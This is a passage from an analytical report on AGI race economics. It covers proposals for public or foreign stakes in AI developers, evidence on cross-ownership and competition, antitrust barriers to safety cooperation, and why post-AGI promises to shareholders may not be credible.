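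Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion comes to about $1,030 each. But for a half stake to be worth that much, the companies would have to be worth about $14 trillion before the tax, and in June OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth about $3.6 trillion. The estimate must therefore include much larger technology companies that also sell AI. At the same 5% rate, a half stake in just those three would pay each American about $260 a year.

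A smaller plan has come closer to giving the public shares in a frontier developer. More than 70 million American children have Trump Accounts, which are government-sponsored investment accounts. Treasury rules introduced in September allow the accounts to hold donated stock, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*. SpaceX plans to give each active account one new share, and Elon Musk has promised another from his own holdings, according to BOL News' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares as Trump accounts top 70 million*. At a recent price of $127.44, two shares would be worth about $255. Two shares for each of 70 million accounts would total 140 million shares, or about 1% of SpaceX.

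| Plan | Size | Votes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's donated stake | 1% to 5% of OpenAI | Not specified | Discussed since early 2025, with no final terms announced |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not specified | Not specified | A proposal, with no legislation to create it |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of larger AI companies | Yes, with equal board representation | Introduced, with almost no chance of passing |
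| SpaceX shares for children | About 1% of SpaceX | Not specified | Company's shares due in December and Musk's in June 2027, subject to approvals |

The donated stake faces legal and political problems. The Next Web pointed out in June that AI companies, which have different structures and investors, had no standard way to transfer shares to the government. Officials also disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured Trump Accounts and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Anthropic said it was not involved in the talks. In October the wealth fund was still a proposal, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

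Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The Democrats will then control Congress, but a new version would still need to survive a probable presidential veto, opposition from the industry and a constitutional challenge to the seizure of private shares.

### Why these plans would not reassure other states

None of these plans changes what China, the UAE or any other foreign state would receive if an American company built AGI first. Foreign citizens would get no dividends, and their governments would get no votes. In Tan's terms, the follower's share of the prize would still be zero, so a foreign project would have just as much reason to launch. A dividend might still be fair to Americans, who will bear many of the burdens of AI.

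A large public stake could even increase the rivalry. The federal government already has a financial interest in AI companies through the 21% corporate profits tax. A 5% stake would raise its total share of a company's profits to about 25%, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%. The US government would then have more to lose from an agreement with China to slow development. A company half-owned by the American state would also look much more like a national project to a foreign government than AGI Corp would.

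Sanders's tax might reduce existing foreign stakes. If companies paid it by issuing new shares, every existing shareholder's percentage stake would halve. HUMAIN's stake in SpaceX would fall from 0.24% to 0.12%, and MGX's stakes would also halve.

By itself, the tax would do little to slow competition among American companies either. The public fund would receive half of each company's gains and bear half of its costs, so a launch that was worthwhile for the other shareholders before the tax would usually still be worthwhile afterwards. The government could use its votes to slow competition, but under Anthropic's present structure, half of the ordinary voting shares would carry only about 25% of the votes. The government's influence there would therefore depend on the board seats in Sanders's bill, which would conflict with the trust's right to elect a majority of the directors.

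### The regulator as an owner

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned that a government with shares in AI companies might hesitate to impose or enforce safety rules that reduced the shares' value. Three days before Trump's remarks about a partnership, he signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to The Next Web. A government that owned shares would have one more reason to keep testing voluntary, since a failed compulsory test could delay a product and lower the share price.

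This conflict may be less serious if the stake is small, because the tax on profits already gives the government a larger interest in the companies' success. But the tax applies to all the companies, whereas OpenAI's donation would make the government a part-owner of OpenAI and not of Anthropic. Officials could then help the government's investment by being stricter with Anthropic. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has made the same criticism of the administration's existing investments, comparing the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

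The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It did so without congressional approval. In early December, Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia. The government's roughly 10% stake in Intel rose in value to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. An official considering a costly rule for AI developers would have to expect public losses on that scale. Trump Accounts would add to the pressure, because the parents of 70 million children could see a rule's effect on their children's savings.

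Sanders replies that public ownership should come with power over the companies. He argues that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. The commission would have instructions to block decisions that harmed the public, a duty private shareholders don't have. Public opinion gives his reply some support. The National cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. If the commission followed their wishes, it could slow the companies down.

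But the commission would also be responsible for a dividend of more than $1,000 a person. If a pause halved the value of the fund, a 5% dividend would fall by about $515 a person. Sanders says the public cannot lose money because it will have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still notice the cut. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10%.

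The government could separate control from profit. In 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions but pays no dividends. A similar share in an AI developer would let officials stop an unsafe launch without costing the public fund money, provided the government held no other shares. Congress could also pass a law giving a regulator that power over every developer, without the government owning a stake in any of them.

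## When competing AI companies have the same owners

Unlike the Gulf states, Google is a serious competitor in the race to AGI, and it owns part of Anthropic. Economists call it cross-ownership when one competitor holds shares in another, and common ownership when the same outside investors hold shares in several competitors, as index funds do. Both are widespread in other industries, so there is some evidence on whether they reduce competition.

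### Why a part-owner might compete less

Suppose companies A and B are racing for a $100 billion prize, and A owns 15% of B. If A wins, it gets $100 billion. If B wins, A still gets $15 billion through its shares. Winning is therefore worth $85 billion more to A than losing, instead of $100 billion more. In the 2013 race model's terms, A's enmity falls from 1 to 0.85. B's enmity stays at 1 because it owns no part of A.

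Shared ownership can also weaken everyday competition. Suppose that cutting its prices would raise A's profit by $10 million and cost B $15 million. B loses more than A gains because customers pay less overall. With its 15% stake in B, A bears $2.25 million of B's loss but still gains $7.75 million, so it cuts its prices. An investor who owns 5% of each company would gain $500,000 from A and lose $750,000 from B, so they would prefer that A not cut its prices.

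Common owners can thus have a stronger interest in weak competition than a company that owns a modest stake in its rival. But managers set prices and decide how fast to train models, so the owners' interest affects competition only if managers act on it.

### The dispute over air fares

The best-known evidence comes from American airlines, several of which have the same large fund managers among their main shareholders. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018) treated each route as a separate market. It calculated an index of common ownership for each route from the airlines' shares of the traffic and the investors' holdings and votes in those airlines, and compared changes in the index with changes in fares on the same route between 2001 and 2014.

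Airline fares were 3% to 7% higher on the average route than they would have been under separate ownership. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, which is evidence against the explanation that fares were higher because investors had bought into airlines with growing demand. Azar and colleagues also tested the effect using BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. The deal increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, and airline shares were too small a part of the deal to have motivated it. This test suggested that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12% in total, with the deal adding about half a percent.

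Shared owners could reduce competition without giving managers secret instructions. Azar and colleagues suggest that diversified funds may just fail to push managers to compete hard, so the managers avoid the effort.

*Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi, 2022) argues that the index misled Azar and colleagues because it combines ownership with market shares, so it could track fares even if ownership had no effect. When Dennis and colleagues recalculated the index with real market shares and fake ownership data, it still had a strong positive correlation with fares. The correlation disappeared when they used real ownership data and fake market shares. The results also weakened when they treated bankrupt airlines differently. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and the original paper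 had assumed that its shareholders kept full control.

Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that one of the tests with fake data did not hold market shares fixed, although Dennis and colleagues said it did. Because the data do not cover every airline on every route in every quarter, that test's index had a strong negative correlation with market shares. The airline evidence is therefore too contested to settle whether fund managers reduce competition.

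A laboratory experiment gives cleaner evidence on cross-ownership, because the experimenters decided who held which shares. Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) had participants set prices for competing firms that owned equal, non-controlling shares in each other. Larger shares led to higher average prices even when participants faced a stranger. Those who played repeatedly with the same partner were also more likely to collude without an explicit agreement. But the stakes were mutual, and participants chose prices, not how quickly to develop a dangerous technology.

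### When shared owners increase research

AI companies that compete less on price won't necessarily spend less on research. An AI company's discoveries often help its rivals, which can read its papers, hire its staff or train on its models' outputs. The company normally ignores this benefit when it sets its research budget, but if it shares owners with its rivals, it has reason to count some of their gains as its own.

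*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) models firms that do research to cut their costs. In this model, the effect of overlapping ownership depends on how much of each firm's research spills over to the others.

| Spillovers | Effect of more overlapping ownership on research | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | Falls |
| Intermediate | Rises | Falls |
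| High | Rises | Rises |

The fewer firms a market has, the more each firm's research generally has to benefit its competitors for common ownership to increase research. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but ideas move quickly between AI companies, so common ownership could plausibly speed up their research.

*Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (Shelegia and Spiegel, 2024) models something closer to a race, between two firms that can hold unequal stakes in each other. Each firm chooses its probability of success, λ, at a cost of kλ²/2, and earns a profit only if it succeeds and its rival fails. In this model, when one firm increases its stake in the other, it invests less and the other invests more.

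To see how large these effects might be, suppose that a lone winner can charge the full monopoly price, as the first company to build AGI might, and earns a profit of π. If A owns 15% of B and B owns none of A, the best choices satisfy

A: kλ_A = π(1 − λ_B − 0.15λ_B)

B: kλ_B = π(1 − λ_A).

A has an extra term because its success would eliminate the profit B might have earned alone, and A owns 15% of that profit. The results below use k = 2π.

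| Ownership | A's chance of success | B's chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| A owns 15% of B | 29.8% | 35.1% | 54.4% |
| Each owns 15% of the other | 31.7% | 31.7% | 53.4% |

The one-way stake mostly shifts progress from A to B. B tries harder because A is a weaker competitor, so the chance that someone succeeds hardly changes. Mutual stakes slow both firms slightly. When the innovation is too small to create a monopoly, stakes can also let the winner charge more. Shelegia and Spiegel show that in this case, slightly raising one of two equal stakes increases total investment. Their model doesn't include a catastrophe that the firms could avoid, so it cannot show whether part-owners would be more careful.

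Overlapping ownership may have a stronger effect on whether a company starts a project. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) model established firms that share owners and are deciding whether to enter a new market. In most cases, more overlap means fewer of them enter. Consumers usually lose from this, but anyone hoping for fewer independent AGI projects might welcome it. In the model, overlap is mostly beneficial only when larger producers have much lower costs, which may be true in frontier AI because each competitor pays for its own enormous training runs.

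### Who owns whom in AI

The largest ownership overlaps in the AI industry involve technology companies that also sell computing power. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amazon was to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds notes that would bring its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all into shares, but it has chosen to keep an ownership cap in place.

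| Owner | Stake | Other dealings with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Competes with it, supplies its computing power and sells its models |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic | The same |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | Competes with it, supplies its computing power and licenses its models |
| Nvidia | Part of a $26 billion share sale by Anthropic | Makes chips for AI developers |

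Google led the $26 billion sale that accompanied the listing, and AMD, Nvidia's rival in AI chips, also took part, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia had previously invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it holds shares in several companies that compete directly with each other.

As an investor in these companies, Nvidia has little reason to care which one wins, but it also sells them chips and could lose sales if the race slowed. Google and Amazon have a similar conflict of interest. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through their cloud businesses, which kept roughly 16 cents of every dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both can earn more as Anthropic grows, even if the race becomes more dangerous.

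A technology company may also buy a stake in an AI developer to compete better in another market. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, cites emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" when Microsoft was considering its investment. His worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and produce a major innovation there. Microsoft's first stake in an AGI developer was thus partly a way to compete with Amazon.

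Index funds have no such business to protect. They hold shares in all the large listed companies that develop AI, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Azar and colleagues cite an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together were the largest investor in 88% of the companies in the S&P 500. An investor that owned the same percentage of every developer wouldn't care which one built AGI first, and would lose heavily if an AI disaster wrecked the economy.

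These funds are still unlikely to slow the race. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, as they do at Anthropic, so the funds have less influence there than they would at a typical airline. OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. The funds also own shares in the banks, retailers and manufacturers that buy AI services, and those companies benefit when developers compete to offer better models at lower prices.

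### Whether Google has slowed down

Google's stake in Anthropic has had no visible effect on its own AI work. Google had invested in Anthropic by February 2023. In April it combined its two main AI laboratories to form Google DeepMind, and in December it released the first Gemini models. Capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025, most of it on servers and data centres. Some of that capacity serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, but the increase suggests that Google is still trying to compete with its rivals.

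Nobody can observe what Google would have spent without its stake in Anthropic, so a small effect on its spending would be easy to miss. In theory, the effect should be small. At the offer price range, the stake was worth about 4% of Alphabet's own market value, and it pays only if Anthropic wins. If Google thought Anthropic and OpenAI were equally likely to win whenever Google lost, it would expect the stake to return less than 7% of the prize in those cases.

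Google has little power to slow Anthropic either. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that Google has no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights at Anthropic. The stake also does not reduce Anthropic's own reasons to race, since Anthropic owns no part of Google. According to thezvi's reading, Anthropic warned in its share registration that it would lose to its rivals if it did not automate the improvement of its own models. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

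### What fewer companies would change

A merger goes further than a stake because it removes a competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A merger that pools two firms' resources has the opposite effect. In Gan's model, danger is also lower when there are fewer laboratories.

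The Chicago model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that holding back would not protect a firm from a catastrophe. The same explanation applies to Tan's players.

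Whether restricting computing power makes AGI safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work without falling behind, but if there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. Limiting their computing power after a merger could undo some of the merger's benefit.

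Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not study partial ownership, so their results are not evidence that minority stakes reduce competition. Google owns part of Anthropic, but the two remain separate competitors with separate budgets. The model does suggest that a company could slow the race without a merger by convincingly committing to move more cautiously. Its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them may be better off, but it is difficult to make such a commitment convincing.

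### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI, and to start assisting it. Keeping this promise would have had much the same effect as a merger. There would have been one fewer competitor, and the leader would have had more staff and computing power. In the Chicago model, both changes would make AGI safer if few companies were racing.

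But OpenAI got nothing in return for the promise, which is often called the assist clause. A stake in the rival could have made it easier to keep. Suppose the rival gave OpenAI 15% of the prize on condition that it stopped. The calculation used earlier for a state that loses its shares if it races shows that OpenAI would do better to stop whenever its own chance of winning was below 15%, even if racing added no danger. With a 40% chance of winning, it would stop only if racing cut the probability of safe AGI by more than 62.5%. The clause's typical trigger, a better-than-even chance for the rival, could be met in either case.

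The wording also left OpenAI so much discretion that it could always have decided that no rival qualified. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter does not define a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" or explain how close to AGI it must be.

The promise now seems to have little force. The April principles omit it, and in a June policy agenda OpenAI (2026) named those principles as the guide to its work.

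### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Even a company that wanted to keep such a promise could face legal trouble. The Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead argues that a company may be free to stop competing on its own, but that assisting a rival would probably require the rival's consent. The two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit production. Paying OpenAI to stop would increase the legal risk. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that drug companies could break antitrust law by paying makers of cheaper generic versions to stay out of the market.

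A different law, the Clayton Act, forbids share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but exempts those made solely for investment. American authorities have generally not challenged stakes below 20% when they saw no evidence of control, according to research that Shelegia and Spiegel cite. Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic fits that pattern. The Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies but later dropped the idea, Data Center Dynamics reported.

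This leniency would be of little use to a company that bought shares in order to race less, because its stated purpose would make the exemption hard to claim and any success in slowing the race would be evidence against the company. In its 2017 decision on the merger of Dow and DuPont, the European Commission wrote that significant common shareholding was likely to reduce the benefits of competition to innovation. People who fear a race to AGI want companies to compete less on innovation.

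The law is also strictest about the features of shared ownership that might help most. A board seat could let one developer see whether another had really paused, but American law limits when competitors can share directors. Sharma wants regulators to enforce that rule and break up the existing cross-holdings, which he believes have already weakened competition. He notes that the government's 2023 merger guidelines specifically cover minority stakes.

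Developers may face a lawsuit even if they don't own any part of each other. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but a contract to share profits and slow down would be a more obvious target than public statements.

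Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter useful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. He proposes several remedies:

- Congress could extend a law that already gives joint research more lenient treatment. It currently excludes agreements to limit output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers.
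- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a specific plan before carrying it out.

Guidance from regulators seems more likely than a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed such an exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though a court might take it into account.

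Felstead's remedies cover testing, information and pauses, but not shares in competitors. An exemption for shares would be harder to justify, because a stake in a competitor gives its owner a reason to compete less on everything, including price, whereas a pause can apply to one kind of model and end when the danger has passed. Congress could instead authorise one shared company and set its terms by law, as it did for satellites when it created COMSAT.

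## Whether a stake would be honoured once AGI exists

If Congress created a shared AGI company by law, a later Congress could repeal the law after the company had succeeded. Any foreign shareholder in an American developer runs a similar risk. The shareholder buys its stake while the United States still wants its money or restraint, but most of the profits would arrive later, when the United States might need neither.

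### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this to explain why states sometimes fight when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off. A state that expects to become much stronger may want to promise its rival permanently generous terms. But no court can hold it to the promise, and once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still can. This can happen even if both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, so better information would not solve the problem.

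In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns were reluctant largely because they could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. A state that closed its AGI project in return for shares would face the same difficulty, because it would have given up its best means of insisting on payment.

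Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how much the rising state can credibly offer. In each period, two states divide something worth 1. They value a payment in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payment now, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M is what the rising state could secure by force once it has become stronger. It will never settle for less than M later, so the most it can credibly offer its rival today is

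1 + δ(B − M).

The 1 is the total available to divide in the current period. If the rival could get more than that by fighting now, no deal will hold.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 10, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Today the two states are evenly matched, so the rival can expect 4 from fighting. If AGI will give the leader a 95% chance of winning a later war, M is 7.6 and the leader can credibly offer only 3.16, so the rival does better by fighting now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of such a war is significant. A crash programme to build AGI first could serve the same purpose as a war if it gave the rival a similar chance of securing its share.

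A slower shift in power makes a deal easier. If the leader's chance of winning rose over three periods, to 65%, then 80%, then 95%, the leader could make payments along the way. Its best credible offer would rise to 4.46, more than the rival could get by fighting.

### What a 30% chance of payment is worth

Suppose a state owns 20% of AGI Corp and thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States will honour the stake after AGI. The stake's expected value is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6% of the company's value. The 30% is only an illustration, since nobody has a good way to estimate the chance.

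In the one-way-stake version of Tan's model, a reliable 20% stake raises the state's trigger for launching from 2 to 2.5, while an expected 6% stake raises it only to 2.13. The table repeats the OGI calculation for a state that loses its shares if it races.

| State's chance of winning if it races | Fall in the chance of safe AGI that makes it stop, if payment is certain | Fall that makes it stop, if payment has a 30% chance |
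|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 60% | more than 88% |
| 25% | more than 20% | more than 76% |
| 10% | none needed | more than 40% |

Promises between two racing teams lose value in the same way. In Armstrong and colleagues' example where no team knows any team's capability, a 43% share for the loser removes the risk of disaster. If each team thinks the winner has a 30% chance of paying, the risk is 71%, barely below the 75% without sharing. The teams could not fix this with a bigger promise, because the winner would have to promise 143% of the prize.

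Even 6% may be too high, because a host has most reason to break its promise when the stake is most valuable. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10, and the host has a 55% chance of honouring the stake in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. The average chance is still 30%, but the 20% stake is worth about 1.9% of AGI's expected value.

A self-interested host government will keep its promise if breaking it would cost more than the stake is worth. Suppose that seizing foreign shares would cost the United States $1 trillion in lawsuits, retaliation and lost investment. If AGI Corp were worth $2 trillion, a 20% stake would be worth $400 billion, and the United States would leave it alone. If AGI raised the company's value to $20 trillion, seizing the same stake would bring a net gain of $3 trillion, and only stakes below 5% would be safe. Promises to honour small stakes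 are therefore more credible, but small stakes do little to discourage racing.

### Dividends without the technology

A host could also defeat the purpose of a stake by paying every dividend but refusing to let the shareholder's country use the best models. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, and OGI's promises about property would not forbid such a refusal. Something similar happened to Iran, which kept its shares in Eurodif but received no fuel.

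A share of the profits gives a rival state money but not strategic position, which may be a more serious problem for it than seizure. If half of the prize is money and half is strategic position, a reliable 20% of the profits is worth only 10% of the prize. With a 30% chance of payment, its expected value falls to 3%. Protecting shareholders from expropriation secures the money at best, unless their contract also guarantees access to the models.

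### Bostrom's safeguards

Bostrom accepts that a host government would be tempted to seize a successful AGI company. He notes that it would probably employ few people for its size and might get the blame for mass unemployment, which would make it an easy political target. He suggests several ways to protect the company's investors.

American leaders could pledge to respect the shareholders' property and repeat the pledge from time to time. The pledge would offer little protection because they would give up almost nothing by making it. A new president could withdraw it, and the embarrassment of doing so would not grow with the value of the shares.

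Breaking a law or treaty that protected the stake would cost the host government more, since it could have to pay damages. However, if Congress passes a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts follow the law. An international tribunal might still award compensation, but tribunals usually base it on the market value just before the seizure. A government that knew AGI was close could seize a stake while the market still valued it at $400 billion, pay that amount and keep all the later gains. If it had a decisive lead, meaning one that no other state could resist, it could also ignore the tribunal.

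Overseas holding companies could own some of AGI Corp's intellectual property. The host country would give up some tax revenue and legal control, and foreign courts could protect income earned in their own countries. That protection would last only as long as the host country cared about foreign courts and markets, and a foreign company's legal title to a model would not keep American officials out of an American data centre.

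Putting data centres abroad gives other governments something to seize if the United States breaks its word. It could also leave the United States with less computing power at home and a greater risk of model theft. A government that seized a data centre might get chips and a working copy of a model, so this safeguard could last for a while after AGI arrives. But the copy would soon fall behind if the United States kept improving its own, and if the United States had a decisive lead, it might be able to disable the site. American chip controls make a large site in Abu Dhabi far more likely than one in China, so the safeguard would be least available to China, the main rival.

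Several countries could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres. Each would regularly send a signed message, and the centres would shut down if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to stay silent to cause a shutdown. The United States would be letting foreigners switch off computers that its economy and armed forces might depend on. It would still have physical possession of them, so with enough time it could remove the mechanism or copy the models to other machines. A decisive lead in AI would make both easier. The keys would also do little to protect a single shareholder. If the United States seized only China's shares and kept paying everyone else, the other countries would have little reason to shut anything down.

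Finally, the host country would give up little by encouraging its politicians and business leaders to invest. These investors would have a strong reason to resist nationalisation of the whole company, but less reason to defend foreigners' shares. If foreign investors own 20% of AGI Corp and the government cancels their shares, every remaining shareholder's portion grows by a quarter.

### Nexperia's Chinese owner

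A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how a foreign owner can keep its shares but lose control. The Chinese company Wingtech had owned Nexperia since 2019. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked an emergency law to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government had not used the law since 1952. It was concerned about allegations that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech, had improperly transferred money and technology abroad.

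In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a trustee. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that members of Nexperia's board brought the case and that the government was not involved. According to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials had already warned that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Zhang remained in charge.

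China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China later lifted the ban, and the Dutch minister suspended the order after seven weeks. But in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and left the trustee in place. Wingtech's holding company owned the shares but still could not use its majority vote, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

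By November 2026 the court-appointed officials were looking for new investors. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech said the officials wanted it to accept a minority stake in the business outside China, and called this "expropriation". The officials denied trying to expropriate Wingtech and said they had not decided to reduce its ownership.

Wingtech has said it will seek more than $8 billion from the Netherlands under a Dutch-Chinese investment agreement, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). The agreement has no exception for national security, but Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* describes an expropriation claim against the minister's order as doubtful, because Wingtech would have to show that the order deprived it of most of its rights. The order gave the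 minister the power to overrule Nexperia's decisions, which may not be enough on its own.

The Netherlands overrode a Chinese owner without having a great military or technological lead over China. But Wingtech owned the whole company, and Wingtech's founder ran it. A foreign fund with a small passive stake would give a government less reason to intervene.

### Russia's frozen reserves

The European Union froze about €210 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia still owns the reserves but cannot use them, and the EU has taken some of the income they produce. The reserves have generated about €8 billion in extraordinary revenue, of which €3.8 billion has reached Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*.

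In December 2025, EU leaders considered using the Russian reserves themselves to fund a loan to Ukraine, but decided to borrow instead. Belgium, which hosts most of the money, feared legal claims and Russian retaliation. In November 2026 Euroclear, the Belgian company that holds €204 billion of the reserves, warned that using them could scare investors away and make it more expensive for Europe to raise capital, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026).

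Reputation has therefore protected Russia's ownership of the reserves for more than four years, but not its access to them, even though Europe badly needed money for Ukraine during the war. A shareholder in AGI Corp could likewise keep legal title to its shares during a crisis but receive nothing from them.

The EU also bypassed its members' vetoes over the freeze on Russian assets. All 27 governments used to have to agree to renew the freeze every six months, which let Hungary demand concessions. In December 2025 the EU used emergency powers to make it indefinite by qualified majority, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Seven things to know about the EU’s €90bn loan to Ukraine*. An investor that relied on a friendly country to block expropriation would have to worry about a similar rule change.

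Russia had invaded a neighbour, and few investors in an AGI company would do the same. But a race to AGI could coincide with a crisis over Taiwan, which would make China's shares an obvious target for sanctions.

### TikTok's forced sale

Under OGI, the United States would have to rule out forced sales like that of TikTok's American business. In April 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 ByteDance transferred control to a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%.

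ByteDance had many influential American shareholders, including Susquehanna, a trading firm whose co-founder Jeff Yass is a major Republican donor. These shareholders did not stop the law, which passed with large majorities from both parties. They may have helped to soften its enforcement, but TikTok also had about 170 million American users whom politicians did not want to upset.

Under the law, a company counts as controlled by a foreign adversary if investors from China or certain other countries own at least 20% of it. It covers apps on which people share content, so it might not apply to AGI Corp, but a Chinese stake at Bostrom's suggested limit of 20% for any one country would meet its test. ByteDance's remaining stake is just below the threshold, which suggests that the US government can tolerate a Chinese minority stake in a sensitive business once Americans control it.

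### What could make a promise more reliable

A host country that expects to need foreign investors again has a reason to treat the current ones well. This argument is good for the years before AGI, when developers need enormous amounts of capital, but weaker afterwards, because a country with AGI might be able to finance itself. Other foreign investors may also decide that a seizure aimed at China does not threaten them. For example, MGX, a state-backed foreign investor, saw TikTok's forced sale as a chance to buy.

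Paying the rival before AGI exists avoids the problem more directly, because the host cannot easily take back money the rival already holds at home. In Powell's formula, only the current period's payment does not depend on what the stronger state will accept later. But the money available before AGI is small compared with the prize. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so early dividends would have to come from borrowing or from the host government. The rival could also spend the money on its own AGI project. The host could pay in instalments as long as inspectors confirmed that the rival was holding back, but such payments can unravel, as they did in Stafford and Trager's model.

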